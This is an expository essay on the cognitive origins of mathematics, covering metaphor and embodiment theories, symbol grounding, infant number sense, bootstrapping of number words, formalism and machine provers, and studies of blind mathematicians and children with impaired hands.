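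Studies have found little relation between mathematical ability and the tendency to link numbers with positions in space. In experiments, people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. Researchers have replicated this result more than a hundred times, and it reverses among people who write from right to left, so it looks like good evidence that people think of numbers as places on a line. Professional mathematicians, however, did not show the effect at all. Perhaps learners use the line and later discard it, but if experts can do without it, it isn't part of what they now know.

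It is also unclear how a metaphor could create an idea from nothing. Winter and Yoshimi report the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's objection that nobody can systematically map a concrete domain onto an abstract one that has no content yet. For example, if you push one drop of water into another you get one drop, but nobody concludes that 1 + 1 = 1. People model addition on pebbles instead of drops, which suggests that they already have some idea of number when they choose the metaphor. Some defenders reply that metaphors only fill gaps in what people already know about the abstract domain. That is a reasonable theory of learning, but accepting it means giving up the claim that mathematics cannot exist without metaphor.

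Most experiments have also tested only simple arithmetic, so the theory is currently best supported there. Winter and Yoshimi knew of no direct experimental test of its account of infinity and very few studies of professional mathematicians.

### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the argument from the body its most general form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find each word defined by more Chinese words, and could keep looking them up forever without learning what any of them meant. Harnad argued that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that its symbols can have meaning only if it can pick out some of the things they stand for with its own senses.

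Only some symbols need this direct connection. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse", before seeing one. Similarly, "two" might get its meaning from the ability to tell pairs from single things, and "prime number" from a chain of definitions. A machine that had the definitions but no direct connections would have only a notation, not mathematics.

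This argument is about meaning, so it does not directly predict what a machine can do. A program that produces correct proofs about prime numbers might still not know, in Harnad's sense, what a prime number is. The safety proposals require only that the proofs be correct, so grounding matters to them only if a system without it finds fewer proofs or chooses worse problems.

Mathematics may also be an exception to the argument. A mathematician defines a group as any collection with an operation that satisfies certain axioms, whether its members are numbers, rotations or shuffles of a pack of cards. Arguably, someone who knows the axioms knows everything "group" means, so the search through the dictionary ends with rules. Harnad's supporters can answer that the definition uses the words "collection" and "operation", whose meanings a learner has to get from somewhere.

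### Inborn systems for number and space

Piaget seems to have underestimated newborns, who respond to approximate number before they have had much chance to handle objects. Stanislas Dehaene, a French neuroscientist, and Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argue that evolution supplied the starting points of mathematics. The best known is the number sense, which gets less reliable as the ratio between two quantities approaches one, so infants can distinguish 8 dots from 16 but not from 12.

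A separate system keeps track of a few individual things exactly. Susan Carey, another Harvard psychologist, describes a test of it in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004). Infants of 10 to 14 months watch an experimenter put objects into a box they can reach into but not see into. If three objects go in, the infants keep reaching until they have taken out all three. If four go in, they may take out only one and not search persistently for the rest. The number sense could not explain this failure, since 4 to 1 is an easy ratio. Carey concludes that infants hold one mental symbol for each object and can hold no more than three.

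Spelke's theory also covers geometry. One inborn system registers the distances and directions of large surfaces, and a disoriented toddler in a rectangular room uses it to work out which corner to search. Another system compares the lengths and angles of small shapes. Neither includes a point without size or a line that goes on forever, so both fall well short of Euclidean geometry.

Dehaene's theory of neuronal recycling explains how schooling could build on such beginnings. People invented written arithmetic too recently for evolution to have produced a brain system for it, so education must reuse circuits that evolved for a related purpose. In Dehaene's theory, this reuse happens as each child develops. *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability* (Penner-Wilger and Anderson, 2013) contrasts this with its own proposal that the reuse happened during evolution, when a circuit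 that already served the fingers, or some third purpose, also came to serve number.

Accounts differ on how much of mathematical ability evolution supplied. The mathematician Leopold Kronecker said that God created the integers and people made the rest. In *Cognitive Foundations of Arithmetic*, Carey considers a version that replaces God with evolution, in which people are born able to represent 1, 2, 3 and so on, and culture adds zero, fractions and negative numbers. Spelke attributes less to evolution. In *Core Knowledge Language and Number* (2017), she proposes that people share the inborn systems with animals, and that children get the natural numbers by combining those systems with the help of language.

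Some critics reject even the word "number" for what infants and animals have. Núñez (2017) disputes the literature that attributes arithmetic to monkeys and even to single neurons. He said in UC San Diego's *Don't Count on Your Chickens Counting* (2017) that numerical cognition is "not biologically endowed". This is partly a dispute about words, since the book he wrote with Lakoff accepts an inborn ability with very small numbers. But he points to a real gap between early ideas of quantity and mathematical ideas. Pantsar (2018), a philosopher, describes the same gap, with the early ideas being limited or approximate and the mathematical ones exact and general.

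Carey and Barner, in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, point out that exact arithmetic also needs one of two ideas that the number sense lacks. One is the successor, the "next number" written S in the proof that 2 + 1 = 3. The other is Hume's principle, that two collections are equal in number exactly when every member of each has its own partner in the other. The number sense represents overall size and has no way to pair off individuals. It also has no "next" number, because 24 and 25 feel the same. Making the number sense more precise would not add either idea, so something else must supply one of them.

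### Number words as placeholders

Carey's candidate is the list of number words. Two-year-olds in many countries can recite "one, two, three, four, five" and point to one object for each word, but they don't yet know what most of the words mean. Researchers test this by giving a child a pile of objects, such as toy fish, and asking for a certain number of them.

1. Children who know only "one" hand over one fish for "one" and a handful for any other number. The handful for "five" is no bigger than the handful for "two".
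2. Six to nine months later they also get "two" right, and still grab a handful for "three" and above.
3. They learn "three" some months after that, and sometimes "four".
4. At about three and a half or four, they can suddenly give any number that they are able to count to.

The older children differ from the younger ones in more than vocabulary, because they also correct their mistakes differently. The experimenter asks for four fish, then tells the child to count them and fix the pile if it is wrong. Children who have understood counting always change the pile in the right direction, and take fish away if there are too many. Younger children can carry out the routine of counting but do not use its result, and they almost always add more fish, even if they have just counted to six.

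Carey calls the step from the first few number words to counting "bootstrapping", and in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) she explains how it could work. The child first memorises the count list as a placeholder, a series of words with a fixed order and no further meaning, like "a, b, c, d". Separately, the child links "one", "two" and "three" to stored examples of small sets, and applies "two" to any set that pairs off exactly with the stored example of two things. The child then notices that counting a set of three ends on "three", which is already the word for a set of that size. This prompts the child to compare the order of the words with the order of the set sizes, where one step along the list goes with one more thing in the set. If the child assumes that this holds for the rest of the list, "seven" must mean one more than "six", even though no stored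 example of seven exists.

Evidence from different languages suggests that grammar helps children learn their first number words. Some dialects of Slovenian have a grammatical form for two things, and children who speak them learn "one" and "two" sooner than children who speak other dialects, despite similar practice at counting. Children learning Japanese or Chinese, which do not mark plurals as English does, learn "one" several months later than English-speaking children.

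Spelke holds that the natural numbers emerge in every human society without instruction, because everyone learns a language. Carey disagrees, citing research on the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who have a full language but no counting words. That research found no representation of large exact numbers. Researchers got the same result with deaf adults who had only their own sign system, with no count list, although they lived among people who count. If these findings are right, language in general is not enough for exact number, and people also need an invented counting system.

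The step is probably less complete than Carey first thought. Rips and colleagues (2006) argue that a child who can count to nine has learned nothing to rule out the numbers starting again after nine, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. Later experiments suggest that understanding comes gradually. About half of the children who have recently learned to count cannot say that one more than four is "five". In another study, four-year-olds shared 15 sweets equally among three people and counted one share but, unlike most five-year-olds, could not say how many the others had. Carey and Barner now leave open whether children who have just learned to count have understood something or have only learned another routine. Children are about five and a half when they show that they know the numbers never end.

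### Fodor's objection to learning new concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no process of this kind could produce a truly new concept. His argument, in slightly simplified form, is this:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about it and confirm the hypothesis.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only from concepts that she already has.
3. Most simple concepts are not combinations of other concepts.
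4. So to form the right hypothesis about a simple concept, the learner must already have that concept, and cannot learn it.

To learn what "seven" means, a child has to consider the hypothesis that it means exactly seven, and a child who can't yet think of exactly seven can't do that. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) explains that Fodor used the same reasoning against Piaget, who believed that children pass through stages, each with a more powerful logic than the last. Fodor objected that a child in a weaker stage couldn't formulate the ideas of a stronger one.

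Carey rejects the first two premises. People memorise telephone numbers without testing hypotheses about them, and an animal that falls ill once after eating a food may avoid it for good. In bootstrapping, the child likewise learns the word "seven" as part of an ordered list before having any hypothesis about its meaning. Later, comparing the list with sets gives the word a meaning that the child could not have stated in advance.

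Fodor's side can reasonably answer that the child may have had the necessary parts all along. Piantadosi and colleagues wrote a program that started with concepts of one, two, three and four things, the order of the count list, and a powerful logic that lets a rule use itself as a step. After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, the program found a rule that works for every set of up to ten things. If the set has one member, the program says "one". Otherwise it removes a member, finds the word for what is left, and says the next word on the list. For three fish, it removes one fish, then another, says "one" for the fish that is left, and moves back up the list through "two" to "three".

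A learner with enough logic can build numbers from simpler concepts. Nobody knows whether young children have that logic. Carey says her opponents assume it without evidence, but concedes that she cannot show children lack it. *Language procedures and the nonperceptual origin of number word meanings* describes another view, in which the logic of number words is itself inborn.

The objection has less force against a machine prover, because its designers give it the logic. The formal language can already express every statement the prover will try to prove, including ones nobody has thought of, so searching among them does not require a new concept in Fodor's sense. The objection matters more for a machine that has to go beyond its starting language. Zeng and colleagues test a simple case of this by asking whether a model trained on sums without zero can work with zero.

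### Mathematics as a game

In the fourth account, mathematics needs only rules. The German mathematician Johannes Thomae compared arithmetic to chess in 1898. A chess piece has no meaning apart from the moves it can make, and Thomae thought mathematicians could treat the signs of arithmetic the same way. His contemporary David Hilbert reportedly said that geometry should still work if one replaced "points, lines and planes" with "tables, chairs and beer mugs". Philosophers call the strict form of this view game formalism. In this view, mathematicians set up axioms and derive consequences from them, and they need not believe that numbers exist any more than chess players need to believe in abstract chess positions.

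*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) applies the comparison to machines. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, mastered both chess and Go without seeing any human games, and Poesia and colleagues wanted a mathematical equivalent. Their prover, MINIMO, starts with random weights and the axioms of one field, such as arithmetic or group theory, and learns from its own conjectures. They call the view behind it "Platonic", after the idea that mathematical truths exist before anyone discovers them. A formalist would deny that there is anything to discover beyond the consequences of the rules. On either view, a learner could reach the theorems from the axioms alone.

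They also identify the main weakness of the comparison, which is that the rules of chess determine who has won, but the rules of arithmetic do not determine which theorems are worth proving. Mathematicians choose their own problems, and much of their skill lies in choosing well. MINIMO instead looks for statements that are hard for it to prove but still within its ability. This keeps the system learning, but it does not ensure that the statements are interesting, since a pointless identity can also be very hard to prove.

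The logician Gottlob Frege also objected to Thomae that people use arithmetic, unlike chess, to work out things such as how many bricks a wall needs. If arithmetic is only a game, its usefulness looks like an accident. A formalist can plausibly answer that people chose these rules because they were useful, but this partly supports the accounts that start from people. Human beings had been counting for thousands of years before anyone wrote down axioms for arithmetic, so even a machine that starts from "nothing but the axioms" starts from a result of human experience.

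### What a proof requires

The origin of a mathematical idea is a separate question from what its proof requires. The pile of pebbles makes it obvious that a + b = b + a, but the two rules for addition, a + 0 = a and a + S(b) = S(a + b), do not, because they treat the two numbers differently. The rules are enough to check any particular case by calculation. Proving it for all numbers also requires induction, the axiom that if 0 has a property, and S(n) has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The proof can be completed with three uses of induction.

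1. 0 + b = b. This is true when b is 0. If it is true for b, then 0 + S(b) = S(0 + b) = S(b), so it is true for S(b).
2. S(a) + b = S(a + b). When b is 0, both sides are S(a). If it is true for b, then S(a) + S(b) = S(S(a) + b) = S(S(a + b)) = S(a + S(b)).
3. a + b = b + a. When b is 0, this follows from step 1. If it is true for b, then a + S(b) = S(a + b) = S(b + a) = S(b) + a, and the last equality comes from step 2.

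This proof does not use piles, so it would hold even if everyone who ever believed the law had learned it from objects. The history of the idea explains why people believe the law and perhaps why they looked for a proof.

Lakoff and Núñez can partly answer this point. They write in their chapter that they are studying automatic, unconscious understanding and not the construction of proofs, so the point doesn't refute their psychological claims. They could add that people accept induction because they can imagine repeating a step again and again, and in the same chapter they trace recursion to the everyday idea of repeated action. But that explains why people find the axiom convincing, whereas a machine only has to apply it.

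The criticism is more damaging to their philosophy, which holds that mathematical objects are ideas in human minds. Frege and the philosopher Edmund Husserl attacked an older view of this kind, psychologism, more than a century ago. If numbers are part of human psychology, then 2 + 2 = 4 might be false for a creature with a different mind, which is very hard to believe. It is also unclear how there could be truths about numbers so large that nobody has ever thought of them. Winter and Yoshimi complain that *Where Mathematics Comes From* does not address these arguments. They also point out that the psychological findings are compatible with every major theory of what numbers are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Cognitive Foundations and Epistemology of Arithmetic and Geometry* similarly notes that a philosopher can use experiments to explain how people come to know mathematics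 without holding that mathematical knowledge itself rests on experiments.

Winter and Yoshimi suggest a way to defend the theory against the problem of other minds. Mathematicians have repeatedly adjusted their ideas to fit regularities in the physical world, and creatures with different bodies would meet the same regularities, so they should arrive at similar mathematics. This is the best available defence, but it makes the particular body matter much less. A learner would need contact with the world, which a system could perhaps get from measurements or from other people's descriptions.

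### What the accounts predict

Lakoff and Núñez say that blind mathematicians are not counterexamples to their bodily account, because people blind from birth can get the same spatial patterns from touch and movement. Everyone who has ever done mathematics has been able to see, touch or move. If any one of these is enough, studies of people can hardly refute the claim that some bodily experience is necessary for mathematics.

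Children who are good at telling which of their fingers someone has touched also tend to be good at arithmetic. This link allows a sharper test because rival explanations of it make different predictions. One explanation is that children connect fingers with numbers by counting on them, in which case children who cannot use their fingers easily should have more trouble with numbers. Penner-Wilger and Anderson instead propose that the brain uses the same circuit for fingers and numbers from the start. They predict that people who never counted on their fingers, but can sense them normally, will still use this circuit when they think about numbers.

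A machine given only axioms has neither a body nor an upbringing, so it can test claims about every possible learner. If it learned mathematics, that would refute the claim that any learner needs a body, an inborn number sense or a natural language, at least for the mathematics it had mastered. It would not show what people need. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the machine might have had too little computing power or a poor training method. The table gives predictions for the stronger versions of each account, because a claim that something merely helps people learn implies nothing definite about a machine.

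| Account | Newborns | People blind from birth | People with impaired hands | A machine given only axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body | No concept of number (Piaget), or very small numbers only (Lakoff and Núñez) | Ordinary ability if touch and movement can replace sight | Difficulty with number, unless other actions can replace those of the hands | Symbols without meaning, and little mathematics beyond routine steps |
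| Inborn systems | A sense of approximate number and some basic geometry | An intact number sense, since it also works for sounds | Ordinary ability, unless the cause also affects brain circuits for number | Poor learning, unless designers build in a substitute for the inborn systems |
| Language | No exact numbers beyond about three | Ordinary ability, given number words | Ordinary ability, given number words | Correct moves with symbols that remain placeholders |
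| Formal rules | No prediction, since the account does not describe development | Ordinary ability, given a notation they can read | Ordinary ability, given a way to write or dictate | Real theorems and proofs, limited only by the search |

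## Learning number without sight or full use of the hands

If ideas of number come from actions such as putting objects into a pile or walking along a path, two-day-old babies should have no such ideas, because they have never done these things. Researchers can test the same claim later in life by studying blind people and people with impaired hands, because each group lacks one of the main ways other people learn about numbers.

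### What newborns connect with number

Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, tested babies in a Paris maternity hospital at an average age of 49 hours. Each baby listened for two minutes to sequences that each repeated a syllable the same number of times, for example four. The sounds continued while a screen showed sets of coloured shapes, and every other set matched the sounds in number. When the sets had 4 or 12 shapes, 15 of the 16 babies looked longer at the matching ones. Another group did equally well with 6 and 18. With 4 and 8, only 11 of 16 babies looked longer at the matching sets, which could have been chance.

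The babies had no obvious way to do this without responding to number. Within each pair of numbers, the sequences with fewer sounds took as long to play as those with more, and the shapes had the same size and spacing. Half the babies heard the larger number and half the smaller, so a preference for fuller pictures could not have produced the result. The main weakness is that Izard and colleagues excluded 50 other babies, mostly for fussing, and kept 48. *Neural evidence for an abstract sense of number in humans at birth* (2026) supports their result with a different method. Electrodes on the heads of 21 newborns recorded a weaker brain response to sets that matched the number of sounds the babies had just heard, as often happens when something is repeated.

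Newborns also seem to connect number with hands. In *Number-action mapping in human newborns* (2026), de Hevia and colleagues showed 48 newborns changes in the number of objects together with changes in how far a hand was open. The babies looked longer when the two changed in the same direction, with larger numbers paired with more open hands. They showed no preference when other shapes with similar openings replaced the hands, so they were probably not just matching "more" with "wider".

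Although this connects number with grasping from birth, it doesn't clearly support the account that starts from the body. In that account, people get ideas of number by acting, but these babies had hardly acted and had not yet had the chance to learn that picking up more things takes a wider grip. If the connection exists before the experience that could teach it, evolution probably prepared it. *Number-action coupling across the lifespan* (Prabhu, Giraud and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on number and movement, describes a theory of why it might have done so. An animal has to judge distances, times and amounts to approach food or escape from a predator, so a single brain system may have evolved to handle all three and guide movement.

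Newborns have some experience of moving, since fetuses often bring a hand to the mouth and open the mouth before the hand arrives (Addabbo, Roberti and colleagues, 2021, *Newborns’ early attuning to hand‐to‐mouth coordinated actions*). A fetus could learn something about its hands this way, but it is hard to see how it could learn which hand shapes go with large collections of objects. A more serious limit is that the babies in these experiments only watched. Prabhu and colleagues caution that sensitivity to the sight of a hand does not show that anyone needs action to represent number.

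The connection is still present at seven to nine months. In *The link between number and action in human infants*, Decarli, Veggiotti and de Hevia (2022) repeatedly showed one group of infants larger numbers with more open hands, and another group the reverse. Only the first group noticed when the pairing changed. Infants of this age have picked up many objects, so this result alone could reflect learning. Together with the newborn study, it suggests that experience builds on an existing bias.

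Newborns may also connect number with space. *A mental number line in human newborns*, by Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues, reports that newborns who had got used to sets of 12 associated 4 with the left and 36 with the right. Those who had first seen 36 associated 12 with the left. This is hard to explain by reading direction or finger counting, since the babies had experience of neither.

However, one well-known effect of this kind in adults has failed to replicate. In a 2003 experiment, people noticed a target on the left faster just after seeing a small digit, and one on the right faster just after a large digit, as if the number had moved their attention. Colling and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 1,105 people in 17 laboratories and found essentially no effect. The older finding that people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand has been much more reliable.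 The failed replication is a reason for caution about claims that numbers automatically direct attention, including those about infants.

### Arithmetic in people born blind

A sighted child can take in a group of objects at a glance, whereas a blind child usually has to touch them one at a time or hear them in sequence. If the number sense develops through looking at groups of objects, people born blind should have a poorer one. Kanjlia, in *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking*, reports a test of this with 24 people blind from birth and 15 sighted people of similar age and education. Both groups heard two series of tones and judged, without counting, which had more. The easiest comparison was 16 tones against 8, and the hardest was 16 against 15. The blind group was about as precise as the sighted group.

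The two groups were also about equally good at arithmetic. Blind participants solved 67% of the timed subtraction problems and sighted participants solved 60%. In division, blind participants scored 30% and sighted participants 33%. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference between them, but a large one is unlikely.

People could reach the same answers with different brain mechanisms, so Kanjlia and colleagues also scanned 17 people blind from birth and 19 blindfolded sighted people. The participants heard pairs of equations, such as 7 − 2 = x and 5 − 3 = x, and decided whether x was the same in both. For comparison, they also decided whether two sentences had the same meaning. The experimenters varied the difficulty of the equations by using one-digit or two-digit numbers and by making x either the result, as in 7 − 2 = x, or part of the calculation, as in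 x − 2 = 7.

In both groups, the equations activated the intraparietal sulcus, a groove near the top of the brain that also responds when people estimate numbers. It was more active for equations than for sentences, and for harder equations than for easier ones. If the region only responded to hearing number words, making an equation harder by moving x should not have increased its activity. People blind from birth therefore seem to calculate with much the same brain system as sighted people.

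The blind group also used part of the occipital cortex, the area at the back of the brain that normally handles vision. This part responded to equations and was more active when the numbers had two digits, while a neighbouring part responded to sentences. In scans of people at rest, activity in the equation area rose and fell with activity in frontal regions used for mathematics, and the sentence area was similarly connected to language regions, which may explain why the two specialised differently. Sighted people showed a weaker version of this pattern. The connections probably exist in everyone, and without input from the eyes the brain can use this area for other things.

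The results show that people can learn ordinary arithmetic without ever seeing a group of objects. Blindness may still affect how people calculate, because blind people's equal scores may partly depend on this extra brain area.

### Three blind mathematicians

Many mathematicians suspect that geometry and topology, the study of properties that stretching and bending don't change, depend more on visual imagination than arithmetic does. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, therefore tested three blind men with advanced mathematical training. Subject A taught arithmetic and geometry at a leading French university. At school he found mathematical Braille so unsuitable that he had to do all his mathematics in his head. Subject B was a prominent researcher in geometry. Subject C had a doctorate on the lambda calculus, a formal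 theory of functions, and worked as a research engineer in computer science.

In the first experiment, they lay in a scanner and listened to difficult statements from analysis, algebra, topology and geometry, along with statements about subjects such as ancient Greece. They had four seconds to think about each one before answering "true", "false" or "meaningless". Someone guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

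| Participant | When he lost his sight | Mathematical statements correct | Other statements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gradually, from age 3 to 10 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| B | At age 11 | 78.6% | 73.3% |
| C | Blind from birth | 44.4% | 64.3% |
| 15 sighted mathematicians (average) | Not applicable | 63% | 65% |

The second experiment tested simpler facts, such as the expansion of (a + b)², and allowed only two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The blind mathematicians and 14 sighted ones took part, and each group averaged 78.6%. On geometry, where blindness might seem the greatest handicap, the three blind men scored 100%, 87.5% and 83.3%, compared with an average of 79.9% for the sighted group.

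Mathematical statements activated many of the same areas in blind and sighted mathematicians, including the intraparietal sulcus and a region low on the side of the brain that responds to written numerals in sighted people. The blind men also had extra activity in the occipital cortex. Amalric and colleagues consider three explanations. The men may have been forming mental images. Visual areas that represent the layout of a scene may have taken on the related function of representing diagrams. Or the occipital cortex may have switched to a completely different function, as it seems to do when blind people process language. The study included only three blind men, who lost their sight at different ages and for different reasons, so the researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

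Amalric and colleagues conclude that a normal brain system for advanced mathematics can develop without visual experience, which is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. Subjects A and B could see for years, and sight probably helped them learn to count and recognise shapes. They support only the weaker claim that someone can learn advanced mathematics after going blind. Only subject C had never seen, and he struggled with the difficult statements, which produced weak activity in his brain. He had less mathematical training than the others, which could explain his score just as well as his blindness could. On the simpler statements, his brain activity was much like theirs, although he got only half of the questions on complex numbers right.

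Historical cases provide better evidence about ability, though not about the brain. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight in his first year and became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, the chair Isaac Newton had held. He also lectured on light and colour. Bernard Morin, a blind French geometer, was the first to construct an explicit way of turning a sphere inside out without tearing or creasing it, given a surface that can pass through itself. Most people find this very hard to picture, even while watching a film of it.

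However, all of these people had a sense of space. Subject C reported vivid mental images for the simpler statements about trigonometry and geometry, and he may have built them from touch and movement. Lakoff and Núñez's theory allows for this, so the blind mathematicians are evidence that mathematics is possible without sight, but not that it is possible without a body.

### How much fingers help with arithmetic

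If mathematics depends on any part of the body, the hands are the best candidate. Most children count on their fingers, and even blind children sometimes do. Early studies suggested that finger awareness, the ability to tell which finger someone has touched, was closely related to number skills. *Putting a Finger on Numerical Development* (Barrocas, Roesch and colleagues, 2020) describes one such study of 41 children, in which finger awareness, handwriting and a test of copying patterns with blocks together explained about 46% of the variance in later number skills. But handwriting and copying patterns draw on many abilities besides finger control.

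Later studies were larger and allowed for more of these other abilities. Among 321 first-graders, finger awareness explained only 1 to 2% of the variance in addition and subtraction, after controls for general intelligence, short-term memory and basic number skills. Another study followed nearly 1,600 children from age five to six and found about 2%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so removing 2% of the variance would reduce the standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores are spread, by only about 1%.

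The true influence of fingers could be larger than this. Barrocas and colleagues point out that children may have learned the basic number skills with the help of their fingers. If so, controlling for those skills would remove part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. Many tests of finger awareness are also unreliable, which makes any real relation look weaker.

Differences between children are also weak evidence about whether finger awareness is necessary for arithmetic. Every child needs oxygen to do arithmetic, but differences in oxygen don't explain who does it best, because everyone has enough. Similarly, nearly all the children in these studies may have had enough finger awareness to learn arithmetic.

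Children who do not use their fingers are more informative. In *The role of fingers in number processing in young children*, Lafay, Thevenot and colleagues (2013) asked 60 children aged four to seven to name a series of pictures aloud and then say how many there had been. Naming the pictures makes it hard to count silently, so fingers are a great help. With 11 to 15 pictures, children who used their fingers were right 73% of the time and the others 2%. The children also had to hand over an exact number of tokens, up to 15. Those who had used their fingers more in the first task were generally better at this one, but some who had never used them did it perfectly. Lafay and colleagues conclude that finger counting is useful but not necessary.

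They also report a study in which blind children counted on their fingers less often than sighted children but were about as good at working out how many things there were. This is stronger evidence that finger counting isn't necessary, since these children could not compensate by looking.

Fingers may not be the only link between movement and arithmetic. People can estimate how many actions they have made, such as finger taps, without counting them. In *Sensorimotor numerosity uniquely supports arithmetic development in children*, Anobile, Martelli and colleagues (2026) find that this ability is related to arithmetic and argue that it makes its own contribution. This is one of the better recent findings for the bodily account. But children who are good at both may have some third advantage, so only a training study could show that one ability improves the other.

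### Training the fingers

Training studies give better evidence about causes, and several have had encouraging results. Prabhu and colleagues report that three weeks of exercises for fine hand movements improved children's arithmetic more than reading practice did. In another trial, teaching first-graders to calculate with their fingers improved their addition and subtraction, and the advantage in addition remained nine months later. In a small study, first-graders had 18 half-hour sessions of finger-based arithmetic. Afterwards, brain areas for touch and movement were more active when they did sums in their heads, even when their hands were still.

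An earlier, much-cited trial trained finger awareness itself. Children traced each coloured path through a maze with the finger that had a sticker of the same colour, and their performance with numbers improved. Other researchers have disputed that result.

These trials support the practical advice to let children use their fingers. They are less useful for deciding whether the body is necessary, because lessons in finger counting also teach counting and addition, such as how to add by starting at the larger number and counting up. The three-week trial of hand movements avoids much of this problem, but a benefit from extra practice does not show what would happen to a child with no use of the hands.

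### Children with impaired hands

Children with cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain damage, can have difficulty with counting and basic arithmetic. So can children with developmental coordination disorder, who are unusually clumsy for their age. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that these children have fewer chances to handle objects, and that trouble carrying out actions in order makes it harder to learn a counting routine. Lafay and colleagues describe a study in which children with cerebral palsy who had poorer hand-eye coordination also had more trouble counting.

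Some of this difficulty may have little to do with understanding number. A child who accidentally touches the same toy twice will get the wrong total even if she understands counting. Brain damage may also affect mathematics without involving the hands. One study cited by Prabhu and colleagues relates the arithmetic difficulties of children with cerebral palsy to working memory and to executive function, the ability to plan and control one's own thinking. Children with hemiplegia, who have trouble using one side of the body, also tend to have problems with written and spoken numbers, but hemiplegia usually results from a brain injury, which may itself affect their mathematics.

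Not every child with a motor impairment has serious trouble with numbers. According to Prabhu and colleagues, some compensate by relying more on words and symbols. Conversely, some children have severe difficulties with number but normal coordination.

Apert syndrome might offer a cleaner test because it affects the hands directly. Children with this rare genetic condition are born with fused fingers. Surgeons usually separate them by about the age of three, but most of the finger joints still do not bend. *A longitudinal study of the role of fingers in the development of early arithmetic* (Hilton, 2024) followed ten of these children in Britain for two and a half years. They were between four and nine years old at the start and had eight to ten fingers each.

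Most of them were behind in arithmetic. On a standard test of written calculation, where the average for all children is 100, eight of the ten scored below 90 and their average was about 80. Poor short-term memory does not seem to explain this, since most scored well above average at repeating lists of digits. The only two children who scored above 100 in calculation had nine fingers each, so a full set of fingers was not necessary for ordinary arithmetic.

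One of these two began the study at age five. At first she could subtract small numbers in her head and count back four from 60 without using her fingers, but she often could not tell which finger someone had touched. Her teacher gave her exercises in finger awareness. After 17 months she identified every touch correctly and had started to use her fingers for harder problems. To work out 36 − 18, she took away ten, then counted back the remaining eight. She had only four fingers on one hand, so she counted both sides of the middle one to make five.

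At five, the other child with nine fingers could not add 2 and 4 after thinking for 23 seconds. At seven, after practice with her fingers, she added 12 to 54 by counting the ones on one hand and keeping track of the tens on the other. A third child had no finger training and preferred counters. At the end of the study, her teachers were still working with her on single-digit sums.

Finger training may well help, as Hilton concludes, but these cases can't separate its effect from those of age and schooling. There was no comparison group, the schools gave different kinds of help, and the child without training also attended a special school. Apert syndrome also affects the skull, and the children Hilton describes in detail had impaired hearing and vision, so the cases don't isolate the role of the hands. They show that children can learn some arithmetic before they have reliable finger awareness.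 They also suggest that fingers are most useful when a problem has too many steps to hold in mind, and that counters or marks on paper can largely serve the same purpose.

### Why fingers and number are connected

The functional account explains the link between fingers and number by finger counting, while the redeployment account explains it by a shared brain circuit. If the functional account is right, children who cannot use their hands should miss something that ordinarily helps to build their ideas of number. Under the redeployment account, they could still have the circuit.

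Magnetic stimulation that disrupts a region on the left side of the brain makes people worse both at identifying their fingers and at comparing numbers. This is the best-known brain evidence linking fingers and number, but the link could come from either childhood habits or evolution.

Several findings favour the functional account. German children often give answers that are wrong by exactly five, as if they had lost track of a whole hand. Effects of this kind are weaker in Chinese adults, who learn to count to ten on one hand. Moving the fingers interferes with addition and subtraction more than with multiplication, while moving the feet does not interfere. This would be expected if the connection came from counting on fingers, because children often learn addition by counting and multiplication by heart.

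An experiment that Penner-Wilger and Anderson describe is harder to explain this way. Participants saw a number, then pressed a foot pedal when they felt a small electric shock to the thumb or little finger. With the palm down, they reacted faster to the thumb after small numbers and to the little finger after large ones. With the palm up, the pattern reversed. All of them counted from the thumb to the little finger, so a habit of connecting the thumb with "one" should have produced the same pattern in both positions. Penner-Wilger and Anderson acknowledge that their own account does not specifically predict the reversal either. The finger's position in space may have mattered more than which finger it was.

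Both accounts are probably partly right. Barrocas and colleagues suggest that people are born with a tendency to connect fingers and number, and that counting on fingers develops it. The newborn study fits the first claim, and the differences between cultures fit the second. The most decisive test would still be to scan people who have normal feeling in their fingers but never counted on them. The children with Apert syndrome do not qualify, because they had abnormal finger awareness to begin with and many later learned to count on their fingers.

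If evolution did redeploy a circuit, Penner-Wilger and Anderson's best guess is that it works like what programmers call an array of pointers, a row of ordered slots that can each refer to something stored elsewhere. Such a structure could keep track of fingers or of items in a count. Numerical ability would then depend on a way of organising information that was first used for the hand, and a learner could have that without having a hand.

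### The limits of evidence from people

Prabhu and colleagues conclude that action helps children build their early ideas of number, and that language and symbols can later take over much of this role or partly replace action from the start. They say that motor experience is "not strictly necessary in an absolute sense". This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, although theirs is a narrative review and they acknowledge that few studies have shown cause and effect.

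There is good evidence that movement matters for some other abilities. Chen and Monroy (2026), in *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, report an experiment with 30 six-month-olds who could not yet crawl. Infants chosen at random to practise moving around in a wheeled walker became better at telling an object from its mirror image. Early movement may also help with geometry, which involves recognising shapes from different directions, but the experiment did not test mathematics.

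Some families in Tajikistan also restrict infants' movement as part of everyday care, using cradles that hold them almost still for long periods. The infants can still see, hear and feel. They sit, crawl and walk later than international standards, but by the age of four or five their motor skills are similar to those of American children. Chen and Monroy say it is still unknown whether such early delays have lasting effects on thinking.

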